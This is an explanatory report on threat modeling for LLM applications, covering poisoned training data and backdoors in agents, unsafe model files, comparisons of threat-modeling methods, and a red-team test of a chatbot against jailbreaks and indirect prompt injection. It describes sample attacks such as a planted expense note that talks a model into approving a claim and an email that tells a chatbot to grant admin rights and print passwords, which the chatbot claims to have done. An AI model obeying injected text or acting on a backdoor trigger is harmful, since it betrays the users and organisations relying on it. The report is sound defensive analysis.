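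However, 0.1% of this data set is about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, using the rare string, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. That was a single training run, and in a run with 20 times as much poison, the rate was lower, at 0.8%. All the models were also trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their percentage. Nobody has yet shown that a few hundred documents can reliably plant a harmful action in a finished agent.

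The two 2026 studies also have conflicting results on model size. Hu and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another and found that it faded more after fine-tuning in larger models. Their largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters, and a brand preference is a different target from a triggered command, so it isn't safe to assume either trend holds for frontier models.

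An outsider planting a simple backdoor is a realistic threat to base models of every size tested. A reliable backdoor in an agent is also a serious possibility, but how hard it would be for an attacker to plant one remains uncertain.

### Downloaded weights

Anyone who uses a downloaded model is exposed to the effects of any poisoned training data that the trainer missed, and the model file itself may also be malicious. Many older model files use pickle, Python's format for saving objects. A pickle file can contain instructions that Python runs while loading it, so opening one from a stranger is as risky as running the stranger's program. The attacker needs no knowledge of machine learning. In STRIDE terms, this is elevation of privilege in the process that loads the model.

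The usual remedy is a format such as safetensors, which holds only the model's weights and a short description of them. Some models still come with their own Python code, though, and a caller who allows it to run has the same problem. Marshall and colleagues pointed out more generally in 2019 that the ordinary software under a model is still easier to attack than the model.

A file that loads safely may still contain a tampered model. Marshall and colleagues compare a poisoned model in a public collection to malware in an app store that the store's owner doesn't know about. A checksum can confirm that the downloaded copy matches the published file, and a signature can confirm who published it. Neither rules out a backdoor, because the publisher may have unknowingly trained the model on poisoned text.

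Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean version. Further training doesn't reliably remove backdoors. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which backdoors with short triggers almost disappeared after one round of safety retraining, while those with longer triggers remained after several rounds.

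### What each side can check

| Question | Trainer | Caller |
|---|---|---|
| Who could write to the training text? | Can trace it, if records exist | Depends on what the trainer discloses |
| Did poison get past the filters? | Can search the data, but not read it all | Cannot check |
| Do the weights contain a backdoor? | Can test, and search the data for likely triggers | Can test, but has to guess the trigger |
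| Is this the file the trainer released? | Can publish a checksum and signature | Can compare them |
| Will the file run code when it loads? | Can choose a safe format | Can refuse an unsafe one |
| What could a backdoor do? | Has little control after release | Can limit the model's tools and permissions |

The trainer has the better chance of stopping poisoned data. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from a page's main text and flagging text added between crawls. But there is too much data to inspect closely, and developers typically evaluate it only shallowly, as Dark Reading (2024) reported.

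The 2019 guidance recommends that callers train sensitive models in-house. That was reasonable advice for a malware classifier, but McGraw put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million, which a town council could not afford. Callers that reach the model over the internet also have no model file to check.

The council has the most control over the last row of the table. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, because this kind of backdoor has to issue its command whatever triggers it. The council could run the model in an isolated environment, give it access only to the pothole system, and have a clerk approve each work order. The backdoor might still be there, but it could do much less harm.

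## Diagrams and asset inventories for an email-processing LLM application

A small German company runs a system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports for them. Like the town council, the company is a caller, and reaches its language models through Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted service. In one of the few published trials of threat modeling methods on a real product, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three methods to this system, compared the results with an OWASP list, and asked seven of the company's developers what they thought.

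### The system and its diagram

Customers send emails with PDF attachments. The system runs checks on each email, such as checking for duplicates. It then extracts the content, combines it with the company's records about the customer and generates a report. It also registers new customers and displays results on a dashboard.

The data-flow diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. STRIDE-per-element would mean 166 checks, compared with 25 for the pothole form. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues narrowed the analysis to the processes that use AI and the flows into and out of them:

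| Process | Flows in | Flows out |
|---|---|---|
| PDF processing | Email attachments | Attachment metadata, processing status |
| Email processing | Validated emails | Processed email data, processing status |
| Record pre-processing | Customer records | Pre-processed records |
| Report generation | Authorization data, pre-processed records | Customer reports |

That brings the total below 60 checks. It also leaves out every data store, both external entities, and the six other processes, including whatever displays the finished reports.

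Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe three of the ten processes as LLM-assisted but analyze the four in the table, and they don't explain the difference. If one of those four never calls a model, two of the methods get credit for finding prompt injection where it can't happen.

### The AI-as-a-Service framework

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues chose the methods by searching the research database Scopus in June 2025 and narrowing 337 papers to eight. They wanted methods for generative AI that someone had already tried on a case. Only two qualified, so they relaxed the requirement for a prior trial to include a third.

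One of the three comes from *Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework* (2024), by security researchers at Ericsson. They wrote it for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, in which operators would offer AI to customers as a service. The analyst starts with an ordinary DFD and sorts its contents into four asset groups: data, models, environment and processes. Each group has a ready-made list of STRIDE threats and possible defenses.

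The lists also include attacks from research on older kinds of model:

- Model extraction: copying a model by querying it many times.
- Membership inference: finding out whether a particular record was in the training data.
- Model inversion: recovering information about the training data from the model's answers.
- Evasion: crafting an input that the model gets wrong, such as spam worded to look harmless.

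### ADMIn

The second method, *ADMIn* ("attacks on dataset, model and input"), starts from known attacks because Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss (2024) think asset lists suit developers and vendors better than organizations that only use AI software.

The analyst takes a standard drawing of how a team develops AI software, from requirements to deployment. After deleting the steps that this team skipped and adding any that are missing, the analyst goes through the rest and attaches every attack that applies. An optional last step sorts the attacks into STRIDE classes. There are nine kinds of attack to choose from:

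| Target | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Theft of data, poisoning |
| Model | Tampering with its logic, copying it, learning its rules through repeated queries |
| Input | Prompt injection, denial of service, evasion, interception |

The drawing shows how a team made a model, whereas the German company's DFD shows how data moves through a finished product. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues therefore had to place the attacks on a different kind of diagram from the one ADMIn was designed for.

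Kumar and colleagues tried ADMIn on two products with help from the products' developers. One is an app that identifies New Zealand's plants and animals from photographs, and the other finds potholes and other defects in roads. Both take only images, so the analysts ruled out prompt injection. The email system was a much harder test of the prompt injection entry.

### ThreatFinderAI

ThreatFinderAI is the only one of the three with its own software. Von der Assen and colleagues divide the work into seven steps:

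1. Choose the asset and the security property that matter most.
2. Draw the architecture.
3. Have the tool extract the assets from the drawing.
4. Have it look up threats to those assets.
5. Discard the threats that don't apply.
6. Choose from the controls that the tool suggests.
7. If the business needs it, estimate the residual risk in money.

The drawing is an asset-enriched data flow diagram (DFD). It has the usual arrows and trust boundaries, plus 72 symbols for AI assets, such as a pretrained model or a training set. Each symbol has a label that the software can read.

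The tool looks up threats in what von der Assen and colleagues call an attack graph, a set of links from assets to threats and controls. Elsewhere, the term often means a map of the steps an intruder could take through a system. The threats come from three published catalogs: ATLAS, the OWASP AI Exchange, and a report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

*Design and Implementation of a Threat Modeling Approach for AI-based Systems* (Sharif, 2023) describes the threat lookup in the software's first version, which used only the ENISA report. The software found the asset's category, such as "data" or "model", and returned every threat listed as affecting that category, so the results depended on how the list had been filled in. The paper's entry for data poisoning lists processes, tools and models as affected, but not data, so a user who marked only a training set would not have seen that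 threat.

The catalogs also change. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* describes the Exchange as a living publication written by more than 170 experts, so a copy stored in a tool soon goes out of date.

Von der Assen and colleagues tested the published tool on a healthcare platform. Four experts had already found 44 threats by hand. The tool's catalogs held 96 threats, including all 44, so users mainly had to pick out the relevant ones. None of the seven users had a security background, but four of them, including a pharmacist, found every threat on the experts' list that mattered.

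In a second trial, a law firm considered using a language model to draft letters of objection. The firm chose customer data as its key asset and confidentiality as the property to protect. The tool found ten assets and displayed the four that were relevant to confidentiality: customer information, case files, and the model's input and output. The analysis set aside the case files as less critical because they came from an outside service. The final three threats were leaks through the prompt, sensitive data in the output, and theft from the customer database.

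Prompt injection is not among them. If the model reads the case files when it drafts a letter, an instruction planted in one of them could make it disclose the customer data that the firm wanted to protect. An inventory that ranks assets only by their value to the owner can easily miss this risk, because the theft of the case files themselves mattered little.

The firm also tried the last step. For each kind of loss, it guessed a range for the number of incidents over ten years and a range for the cost per incident. The tool then drew 100,000 random combinations from those ranges. Its "pessimistic" total is supposed to be one that losses would exceed only one time in five. All three pessimistic totals are hard to reconcile with the firm's guesses, because they exceed its highest number of incidents multiplied by its highest cost. For lost customers, the upper guesses were five incidents at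 500,000 Swiss francs each, or 2.5 million, but the tool gave 2.7 million.

### What an inventory adds to the diagram

On an ordinary DFD, report generation is a circle with two arrows going in and one coming out. The reader can't tell which model it calls, what instructions the company gives that model, or who wrote the text that reaches it. An asset inventory for the email system would need at least four more kinds of entry:

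| Asset | Where it is on an ordinary DFD | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Inside a process | The company's instructions, who can edit them, and which customer text joins them in the context window |
| Pretrained model | Inside a process or an outside service | The provider, the version, and who can replace it |
| Retrieved data | An arrow from a data store | Who originally wrote the text |
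| Tools | Arrows to stores and other processes | Each action that the model can trigger, and with what permissions |

The third row is easy to overlook because a customer record looks like the company's own data, even though it may contain text that the system copied from an email months earlier. Once that text is in a database, the diagram doesn't distinguish it from text an employee typed.

*ThreatFinderAI* (Von der Assen, Huertas and colleagues, 2024) includes a fuller diagram of a customer service chatbot, inspired by an experiment at the telecom company Swisscom. The diagram has three trust boundaries, around the public website, the company's private cloud and the outside provider's model. Inside them are customers' questions, the steps that split and index documents, the search for relevant passages, and the passages themselves. The diagram also shows that some of the passages come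 from customer forums. The chatbot only answers questions, so the example doesn't cover tools.

A company may already have part of this information in an AI bill of materials, which No Starch Press' *Practical AI Security* describes as a structured inventory of a system's components. The analyst can check the inventory to find out which model the product uses, but still needs the diagram to see that a stranger's PDF reaches that model.

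### Coverage of the OWASP list

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues matched the threats from each method to the 2025 edition of OWASP's top ten. This table shows where on the diagram each method found each risk:

| OWASP risk | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | None | 4 processes | 4 processes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4 processes | 3 flows | 4 processes, 3 flows |
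| Supply chain | None | None | None |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 processes, 5 flows | 4 processes, 5 flows | 8 flows |
| Improper output handling | None | None | None |
| Excessive agency | None | None | None |
| System prompt leakage | None | None | None |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | None | None | None |
| Unbounded consumption | 2 processes | 2 processes | 2 processes |

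The AI-as-a-Service framework found three of the nine applicable risks, while ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI both found the same four. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues conclude that ThreatFinderAI gave the broadest support, but its only advantage over ADMIn is that it found information disclosure in more places.

Missing prompt injection is a serious failure for a system that reads strangers' emails, though the failure may be partly due to labeling. The framework lists evasion, which Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe as manipulating outside inputs to change the model's behavior or bypass the intended processing. That description would fit an email with hidden instructions. Telecom security specialists sometimes group the two, as ENISA's *AI ML Security in Mobile Telecommunication Networks* (2024) does. A team using the framework might therefore have considered prompt injection under "evasion",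 but only by making the connection itself.

The poisoning row probably overstates how well the methods performed. The company doesn't train models, but all three methods get credit for finding poisoning threats on flows such as incoming attachments, because Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues count any manipulated data fed into a workflow as data poisoning. A false figure in a customer's PDF could spoil that customer's report, but it wouldn't change the model.

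### Why five rows are empty

Supply-chain risks come from the product's dependencies, such as a software library or the model provider. Many of these dependencies exchange no data with the product while it runs, so a DFD has no arrow for them. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found no symbols or threat entries for them in any of the three methods. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) proposes a separate step for them. After considering what attackers could do to assets within the product, the analyst considers what the product inherits from assets that someone else made. For the email system, this would include everything that happened to the model before the company first called it. Von der Assen and colleagues tell ThreatFinderAI's users to draw the data collection behind a pretrained model, but an analysis limited to four processes and their flows would leave it out.

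Improper output handling involves both the model that produces an output and the component that receives it. For example, a customer's PDF could cause the model to put a malicious link in a report, but the harm depends on the dashboard displaying that link as genuine. The analysis covered the report as it left the model but not the dashboard that would display it.

Excessive agency means that a model can do more than its task requires. An arrow from a process to a data store shows that the model can write there, but not whether it can also delete records. The threat lists mostly cover what an attacker could do to an element, not what the element is allowed to do. *MATRA* (2026), a newer method for agents, starts with the possible harm to each asset, then uses attack trees to judge how likely that harm is in a particular deployment.

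A catalog of attacks is unlikely to include misinformation, which can occur without an attacker. The missing match for system prompt leakage is harder to explain, because ThreatFinderAI treats prompts as assets and its catalogs include leaks of sensitive input. It may be missing because Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues left a cell empty unless the match was clear. Someone else might have counted a leaked prompt as information disclosure.

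One system is enough to show that these methods can miss whole categories of risk, but not how often they do, and the ranking might differ for another product. The gap in coverage of excessive agency would be far more serious for an agent with many tools than it is here.

Scoring against the OWASP list also gives no credit for finding ordinary attacks. For example, someone could forge a customer's email address and ask for that customer's report. STRIDE classes this as spoofing, so users of the AI-as-a-Service framework may well have identified it, but the OWASP top ten doesn't include it. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues didn't run plain STRIDE for comparison, so their results don't show how much the AI-specific additions contributed. OWASP also publishes one of the catalogs behind ThreatFinderAI, which may have made that tool's threats easier to match to the top ten.

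### What seven developers thought

The seven developers rated each method on a six-point scale for seven qualities, including whether it found important threats, whether it suggested clear defenses, and how much effort regular use would take. ThreatFinderAI had the highest average rating for all seven. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve people as well as software, such as relying too heavily on a model's output.

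The developers scored the methods after reading a report by the researchers that described each method, its results and its coverage of the OWASP list. A high score for finding AI threats may therefore just reflect the coverage table. The scores for effort are even weaker evidence, because none of the developers had applied the methods and they had to guess how much work each would take. The seven people who used ThreatFinderAI on the healthcare platform gave it an average usability score of 62 out of 100, with individual scores from 45 to 85.

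ADMIn did worse than the others at offering clear defenses and fitting into existing work. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues credit it with guidance on priorities and mitigation, but Kumar and colleagues provide neither and leave risk assessment to future work. Many of the attacks on models in ADMIn were also irrelevant to a company that rents its models.

The developers' comments are more informative than their scores. The developers consistently named prompt injection, data poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information as the most valuable findings. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said that the team on its own would not have spotted data leaking through cloud services. The team already had a language model reading customers' emails, so it learned something it needed to know even from an incomplete threat list.

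Most of what they wanted before adopting any of the methods had little to do with AI. They asked for checklists, a short training session, someone clearly responsible for the work, and a way to turn each threat into a ticket in their existing task tracker.

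## Threat lists for teams that call someone else's model

In July 2026, Shostack published PHANTOM-B for teams that call someone else's model. It is close to the checklist that the German company's developers wanted. It has eight entries and fits on a wallet card, and Shostack says in *Why PHANTOM-B?* that a team can apply it in under an hour. Two months earlier, Regine Tsafac Nkombong and Franziska Schwarz rewrote the six STRIDE classes for generative AI in *STRIDE-AI*, which is unrelated to Mauri and Damiani's method of the same name.

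### The eight threats in PHANTOM-B

Shostack gives the example of a language model that processes expense claims. An employee submits a bill from the Ritz with a note about a grandmother who found it better to approve an occasional out-of-policy expense than to argue about it. If the company has no other controls, the claim is approved.

Shostack uses the example only for prompt injection, but a team can use the other seven entries to ask questions about the same system. The last column lists some possible answers.

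| Threat | Meaning | In the expense system |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions | The grandmother note |
| Hallucination | The output conflicts with facts, math or common sense | The model cites a travel policy that doesn't exist |
| Anthropomorphization | People treat the model as a thinking being | The team tells the model to be honest and expects guilt to do the rest |
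| Non-explainability | Nobody can say why the model gave an answer | An employee asks why the company refused a claim, and the model makes up a plausible reason |
| Training issues | The training data was bad, by accident or through poisoning | The model learned from forum jokes about padding expenses |
| Over-reliance | People accept the output because checking it takes effort | Managers stop looking at approved claims |
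| Missing security engineering | The team skipped ordinary security work | Any employee can open a colleague's receipts |
| Biases | The model treats some groups or cases differently | The model flags claims in imperfect English more often |

Anthropomorphization is the least familiar entry because the team makes the mistake, not the model. A team may write "do not approve luxury hotels" in the model's instructions because that would work on an employee. In the white paper, Shostack wonders whether naming the forbidden thing makes it more likely. A month later, Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026), a summary of his conference talk, states as fact that such instructions tend to backfire, but neither source gives evidence.

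### What Shostack left out

PHANTOM-B covers only the LLM parts of a system. In Shostack's diagram of a product built on a downloaded Llama model, those are the front end and the program that runs the model. STRIDE still applies to the whole product, including those two parts. The expense team would therefore also need STRIDE to consider someone logging in as a colleague or changing a claim after approval.

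The list also leaves out defenses. Shostack says other sources cover them well and they change faster than the threats. Leaving them out keeps the card short, but the team has to look elsewhere for an answer to "What are we going to do about it?" For the grandmother note, ordinary code could send every claim above a certain amount to a manager, regardless of the model's output.

Finally, Shostack wants teams to use the entries as prompts for thought rather than as categories. A team starts from a general threat and looks for specific ways it could happen in its own product. Once the team has found one, it doesn't matter which entry it belongs under. The approved Ritz bill, for example, involves prompt injection, and also over-reliance if nobody reviews the model's decisions.

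### The 2026 version of STRIDE

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz kept the six STRIDE classes but gave each a new meaning:

| STRIDE class | New meaning | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A fake service offers free access to GPT-4 and records the code that users paste into it |
| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | An attacker plants a backdoor in training data |
| Repudiation | Provenance loss | Someone turns off the logs, so nobody can trace a harmful output to its cause |
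| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Repeated queries to a medical model reconstruct patients' data |
| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | Inputs designed to use as much energy and time as possible slow the model down |
| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A prompt talks the model out of its safety training |

The method has four steps:

1. Map the data flows from the point where data enters to the model's output, and mark the "probabilistic trust boundaries".
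2. Go through the six classes at each boundary.
3. Build attack trees for the threats.
4. Choose defenses according to a risk score, which is likelihood times impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz don't define "probabilistic trust boundary." They may mean a boundary where a control, such as an instruction telling the model to ignore commands in emails, stops an attack only some of the time. The label would be a useful warning on a diagram, but they give no rule for deciding which boundaries should get it, so two analysts could easily mark the same system differently.

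The new meanings are also narrower than the old ones. Information disclosure used to cover any leak, and model inversion is only one kind. If an email causes a chatbot to reveal another customer's order, the data comes from the context window, not from training, so the leak isn't model inversion and an analyst who dropped the original classes could miss it. Poisoning and model inversion are mainly problems for whoever trains the model, and a team that only calls it can do little about them.

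### The chatbot test

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried their framework on a chatbot in a sandbox, isolated from real users. The chatbot ran on Llama 3 8B, a small model with downloadable weights. It read customers' emails and used a retrieval system to answer questions about a fictional company's products. In their analysis, they identified the emails as a critical route for attackers and rated indirect prompt injection as a likely threat.

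They then assembled 50 attack prompts, ten of each kind, and ran each one three times because the model's answers vary. An attack succeeded if the chatbot strayed from its assigned task, revealed any part of its system prompt (the company's standing instructions), or produced prohibited content. Two reviewers judged the answers independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

After the first round, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz added two defenses. They stripped formatting code from retrieved documents and wrapped the retrieved text in tags that marked it as a customer's email.

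| Kind of attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak (asking the model to break its rules) | 70% | 10% |
| Payload splitting (spreading a command over parts of an email) | 90% | 20% |
| Context manipulation | 80% | 15% |
| Role-play escalation | 85% | 20% |
| Indirect injection through retrieved documents | 75% | 10% |
| Overall | 80% | 15% |

The drop is large, but some details are puzzling. As described, both defenses apply only to retrieved text, not to what a user types into the chat, yet direct jailbreaks fell almost as much as indirect injections. The new system prompt may have contained more than the tags, but the paper doesn't mention anything else. The percentages also look rounded, since 85% of 30 runs would be 25.5 successes.

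In one example, an email contained instructions for the chatbot to make an angry customer an administrator and print the user database. The chatbot replied that it had done both and listed names and passwords. But Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz describe no tool that would let the chatbot do either, so it may have invented the whole reply.

The rates also depend on what counts as success. Microsoft's severity ratings for AI vulnerabilities don't count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability, so a reviewer who followed them would probably report lower rates both before and after.

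Running attacks before and after adding the two defenses is a reasonable way to test them on one model, but it can't show whether the threat modeling helped. To test the framework, a second team would have had to examine the same chatbot with ordinary STRIDE, or with no method, and choose its own defenses. That team might well have chosen the same ones, since prompt injection is first on the OWASP list and Microsoft includes marking untrusted text among the common defenses.

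Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz lowered their likelihood score from 4 to 2 after the fix and left impact at 5, so the risk score, which is the product of the two, fell from 20 (critical) to 10 (medium). Microsoft warns against multiplying scores this way because a low likelihood can make a severe risk look acceptable. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed would be about 80%.

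### Overlap and evidence of use

Shostack criticizes the OWASP list for overlapping entries, such as sensitive information disclosure and system prompt leakage, but his own entries overlap at least as much. He uses four bullet points to distinguish bias from poisoned training data, and the distinction is still hard to apply when bad data entered the training set by accident. He also describes one of his entries, "missing security engineering", as a catch-all.

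This overlap does little harm in a design meeting, where at worst someone raises the same problem twice. It is more of a nuisance when a company wants to count its threats or assign each one to a team. The six classes in the 2026 STRIDE-AI are easier to use for that, although they overlap too, since a backdoor that switches off a model's safety training is both poisoning and alignment bypass.

There is little evidence that either list works well in practice. Shostack says he developed and validated PHANTOM-B with very large cloud companies and major banks, and Shostack + Associates adds that earlier versions weren't good enough to release. Neither has published which threats those clients found or missed with it, and the company sells training, so it benefits if PHANTOM-B is seen to work. The published evidence for the 2026 STRIDE-AI is limited to a test of the one chatbot, which its creators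 chose and tested themselves. They acknowledge that the risk scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgment and plan a study with several assessors.

### Whether hallucination and bias belong on a security list

The lists differ most in how they treat failures that involve no attacker. Most of PHANTOM-B's entries can cause harm when nobody is attacking. STRIDE-AI's six classes leave out hallucination, and the framework covers bias only as something that comes in with outside data.

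*The Pentagon, China, AI and PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) discusses a case that such a list could easily miss. CNN reported that the US military nearly acted against a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. An analyst had used a chatbot, which misidentified the ship's cargo. Shostack thinks a team prompted to consider over-reliance might have added a checkpoint, such as asking whether the analyst had checked the key facts.

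A human checkpoint may not be enough, though. Shostack (2026), in *Appsec roundup*, also cites the Dutch scandal in which officials wrongly accused 26,000 families of tax fraud, even though civil servants had reviewed every case the algorithm flagged. The scandal resulted from a mix of over-reliance on the algorithm and decisions that nobody could explain.

Microsoft's guidance on AI threat modeling supports including these failures. It lists users' safety and their trust in the system among the assets to protect, and incorrect answers can damage both even when there is no attacker. Kohnfelder and Garg's original definition of a threat also included harm caused without malice.

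If security teams leave these failures out, other teams may not pick them up. For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) read the vulnerability-reporting policies of 264 AI vendors. Seven policies mentioned hallucination, and only one of those accepted reports about it. Yet discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents involving vendors in the sample. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that this share is probably inflated, because the incident database relies on news coverage and companies often fix technical flaws quietly.

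Attackers can also exploit a model's accidental failures. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, asked two models for web addresses connected with 913 brands. About 88,000 of the addresses were on unregistered domains. An attacker can register such a domain and wait for a model to give people the address. In one case, a criminal set up a phishing site on a domain that the researchers had flagged 23 days earlier, though the criminal may have thought of the name without a model's help. A team that treated hallucination purely as a quality problem would have had little reason to consider this risk.

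The best argument for keeping these failures out is that they need different methods. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes security, which protects a system from its surroundings, from safety, which protects the surroundings from the system. She considers threat modeling a poor way to assess harms that the system itself causes. She would instead define the conditions in which the system should work, then rate the severity and likelihood of each hazard under those conditions. A threat model could be part of that assessment. But she concedes that nobody has a good way to estimate how likely a machine learning model is to fail, and her approach needs that estimate.

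Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental errors but doesn't stop an attacker, who can change the message and compute a new checksum. Detecting deliberate changes requires a secret key shared by the sender and receiver. Similarly, checking a random sample of claims in the expense system would give a good estimate of how often the model makes mistakes, but could easily miss the one employee who has found a note that manipulates the model.

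Another objection is that a security team may have no way to fix these problems. Some vendors exclude them from their reporting programs because outsiders can't reproduce them consistently or the vendor can't repair them directly. A threat list that produces many such findings could take time the team needs for flaws it can fix.

These objections are stronger against having security staff handle every failure than against having a design team think of them all. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) classes hallucination and bias as safety problems and attacks as security problems, but covers both in one framework. Microsoft also separates the two after the design stage. Its severity tables rate security vulnerabilities from low to critical, while unfair or hateful output is on a separate, unrated list.

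It makes sense for a team with an hour to spare to include hallucination and bias in its threat list, if someone takes on the follow-up work. The expense team's security engineer can add a spending limit that applies no matter what an employee writes in a note. The team may need someone else to check whether the model unfairly flags claims in imperfect English, which requires comparing its decisions on many similar claims.

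## Attack trees and attack-defense trees for a healthcare assistant

A threat list describes threats one at a time, but an attacker may need to carry out several in sequence. Someone who wants to study a model's weights, for example, may first have to break into the server that holds them. Attack trees can show such sequences. Three papers model threats to an LLM assistant that answers medical questions from patients and doctors. The first, Nagaraja and Bahsi's *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (2025), presents an ordinary STRIDE analysis. In two papers from March 2026, the same researchers arranged the threats into attack trees and then added defenses and scores.

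### The assistant and its diagram

Nagaraja and Bahsi based the assistant on openCHA, an open-source framework for health chatbots. A patient or doctor types a question into a web application, which passes it to an orchestrator. The orchestrator consists of two programs, the task planner and the task executor, and a data store called the data pipeline. The task planner works out the steps and sends prompts to the language model. The task executor fetches whatever the question requires, such as a translation, the patient's record or an article from an outside medical knowledge base. Both programs keep their intermediate results in the data pipeline.

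The data-flow diagram has 5 external entities, 7 processes, 4 data stores and 33 data flows. STRIDE-per-element would require more than 160 checks. For lack of space, the paper gives results for only one element of each type: the user, the data pipeline, the model, and the flow from the user to the web application.

Nagaraja and Bahsi drew the model as a process because a data store would not have been checked for spoofing or elevation of privilege. Their hospital downloads a model and runs it on its own machines. If the hospital used a hosted model instead, they would have drawn it as an external entity and checked it only for spoofing and repudiation. They class prompt injection as tampering, so a hospital with a hosted model would have to look for that threat in the data flows into the model.

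### Eight zones and three families of threat

The trust boundaries divide the diagram into eight zones:

| Zone | What is inside | Trust assumption |
|---|---|---|
| User | Patients and doctors | Untrusted |
| Healthcare platform | The platform and its patient database | The parts trust each other |
| External resources | Translator, knowledge base, analysis models | Untrusted |
| Orchestrator | Task executor, task planner, data pipeline | The parts trust each other |
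| LLM interaction | The model | Data going in or out is untrusted |
| External communication | The site that supplies the model | Untrusted |
| Model management | The program that installs models, and its store | The parts trust each other |
| Logging and metrics | The monitoring program and its logs | The parts trust each other |

Nagaraja and Bahsi take their threats from ATLAS, the OWASP list and ordinary security work, and sort them into three families. Conventional threats, such as eavesdropping and stolen passwords, target the infrastructure. Adversarial machine learning threats target the model, for instance by copying it or supplying a fake update. Conversational threats manipulate the model's input, and prompt injection is the main one.

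Prompt injection appeared twice in the analysis, on the flow from the user and in the model. For the first, security staff could filter the incoming text, and for the second, data scientists could train the model to reject malicious prompts. Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that these teams often work separately, so neither may know what the other has covered.

Some of the exclusions are harder to defend. The analysis leaves poisoned training data to the supplier's service agreement, but a hospital that downloads a free model may not have one. It also leaves out over-reliance and assumes the model's outputs are trustworthy, even though the table treats data leaving the model as untrusted. A program that receives a wrong dose from the model has no way to distinguish an attack from an ordinary error.

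### Whether flows inside a zone are safe

Nagaraja and Bahsi concentrated on flows that cross a boundary between zones. They assumed that flows within a zone were secure because components in the same zone trust each other.

An attacker could hide an instruction in a knowledge-base article. The text crosses one boundary when the task executor fetches it, then passes through the data pipeline, where the analysis treats the text as safe. It crosses another boundary when the task planner sends it to the model, and by then it seems to come from the planner, a trusted program. The text may also stay in the pipeline and end up in a later prompt.

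The assumption may be reasonable for the programs themselves, since the planner is unlikely to be connected to a fake executor, but it doesn't hold for the text they pass along. Nagaraja and Bahsi's own later attack trees contradict it by including poisoned memory and forged tasks inside the orchestrator. Even the 2025 analysis covers tampering in the data pipeline. Microsoft's older advice is safer, because it gives flows inside a boundary less attention while still including them.

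### Attack trees for three goals

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) reorganizes the threats around three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records, and denying access to the system. Each goal has its own tree, and the trees also cover fine-tuning, which the 2025 analysis excluded.

Every path has three parts. The preconditions are what must already be true, the execution is what the attacker does, and the impact is the resulting harm. In one example, the assistant uses outside sources without checking their text (precondition), an attacker hides an instruction in one of them (execution), and the model recommends a drug the patient should not take (impact).

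The tree for medical procedures has five main branches. The last column rates how likely each kind of attack is to succeed, from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain).

| Branch | Preconditions | Execution | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Control of the prompt channel, for example through a stolen account or an infected computer | Give the model instructions, directly or through an outside source | 4 |
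| Session mismanagement | Weak login checks, poor separation of users, or old context left in memory | Take over a session or alter what it remembers | 3–4 |
| Orchestration errors | Weak authentication, missing integrity checks, or unchecked shared memory | Add or misroute tasks, poison the memory, or impersonate a tool | 2–3 |
| Model tampering | Access to the model's files and no check for changes | Poison, replace or copy the model | 2–3 |
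| Interception of the web session | A position on the network between user and application | Change a question on its way to the assistant | 3 |

The ratings depend on how much medical and technical knowledge the attacker needs. Prompt injection gets a 4 because it requires only a user's access and no medical training. To tamper with the orchestrator, an attacker must know how the hospital orders tests and prescribes drugs, and must be able to alter internal messages.

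The tree for leaked records covers stolen sessions, cached text that reaches the wrong user, and attacks that recover patients' data from a model trained on it. The tree for denied access includes floods of prompts and agents that call each other in an endless loop.

### The highest-rated risks

Nagaraja and Bahsi published detailed ratings only for the first goal. They multiplied likelihood by impact, which they also rated from 1 to 5:

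| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorized procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

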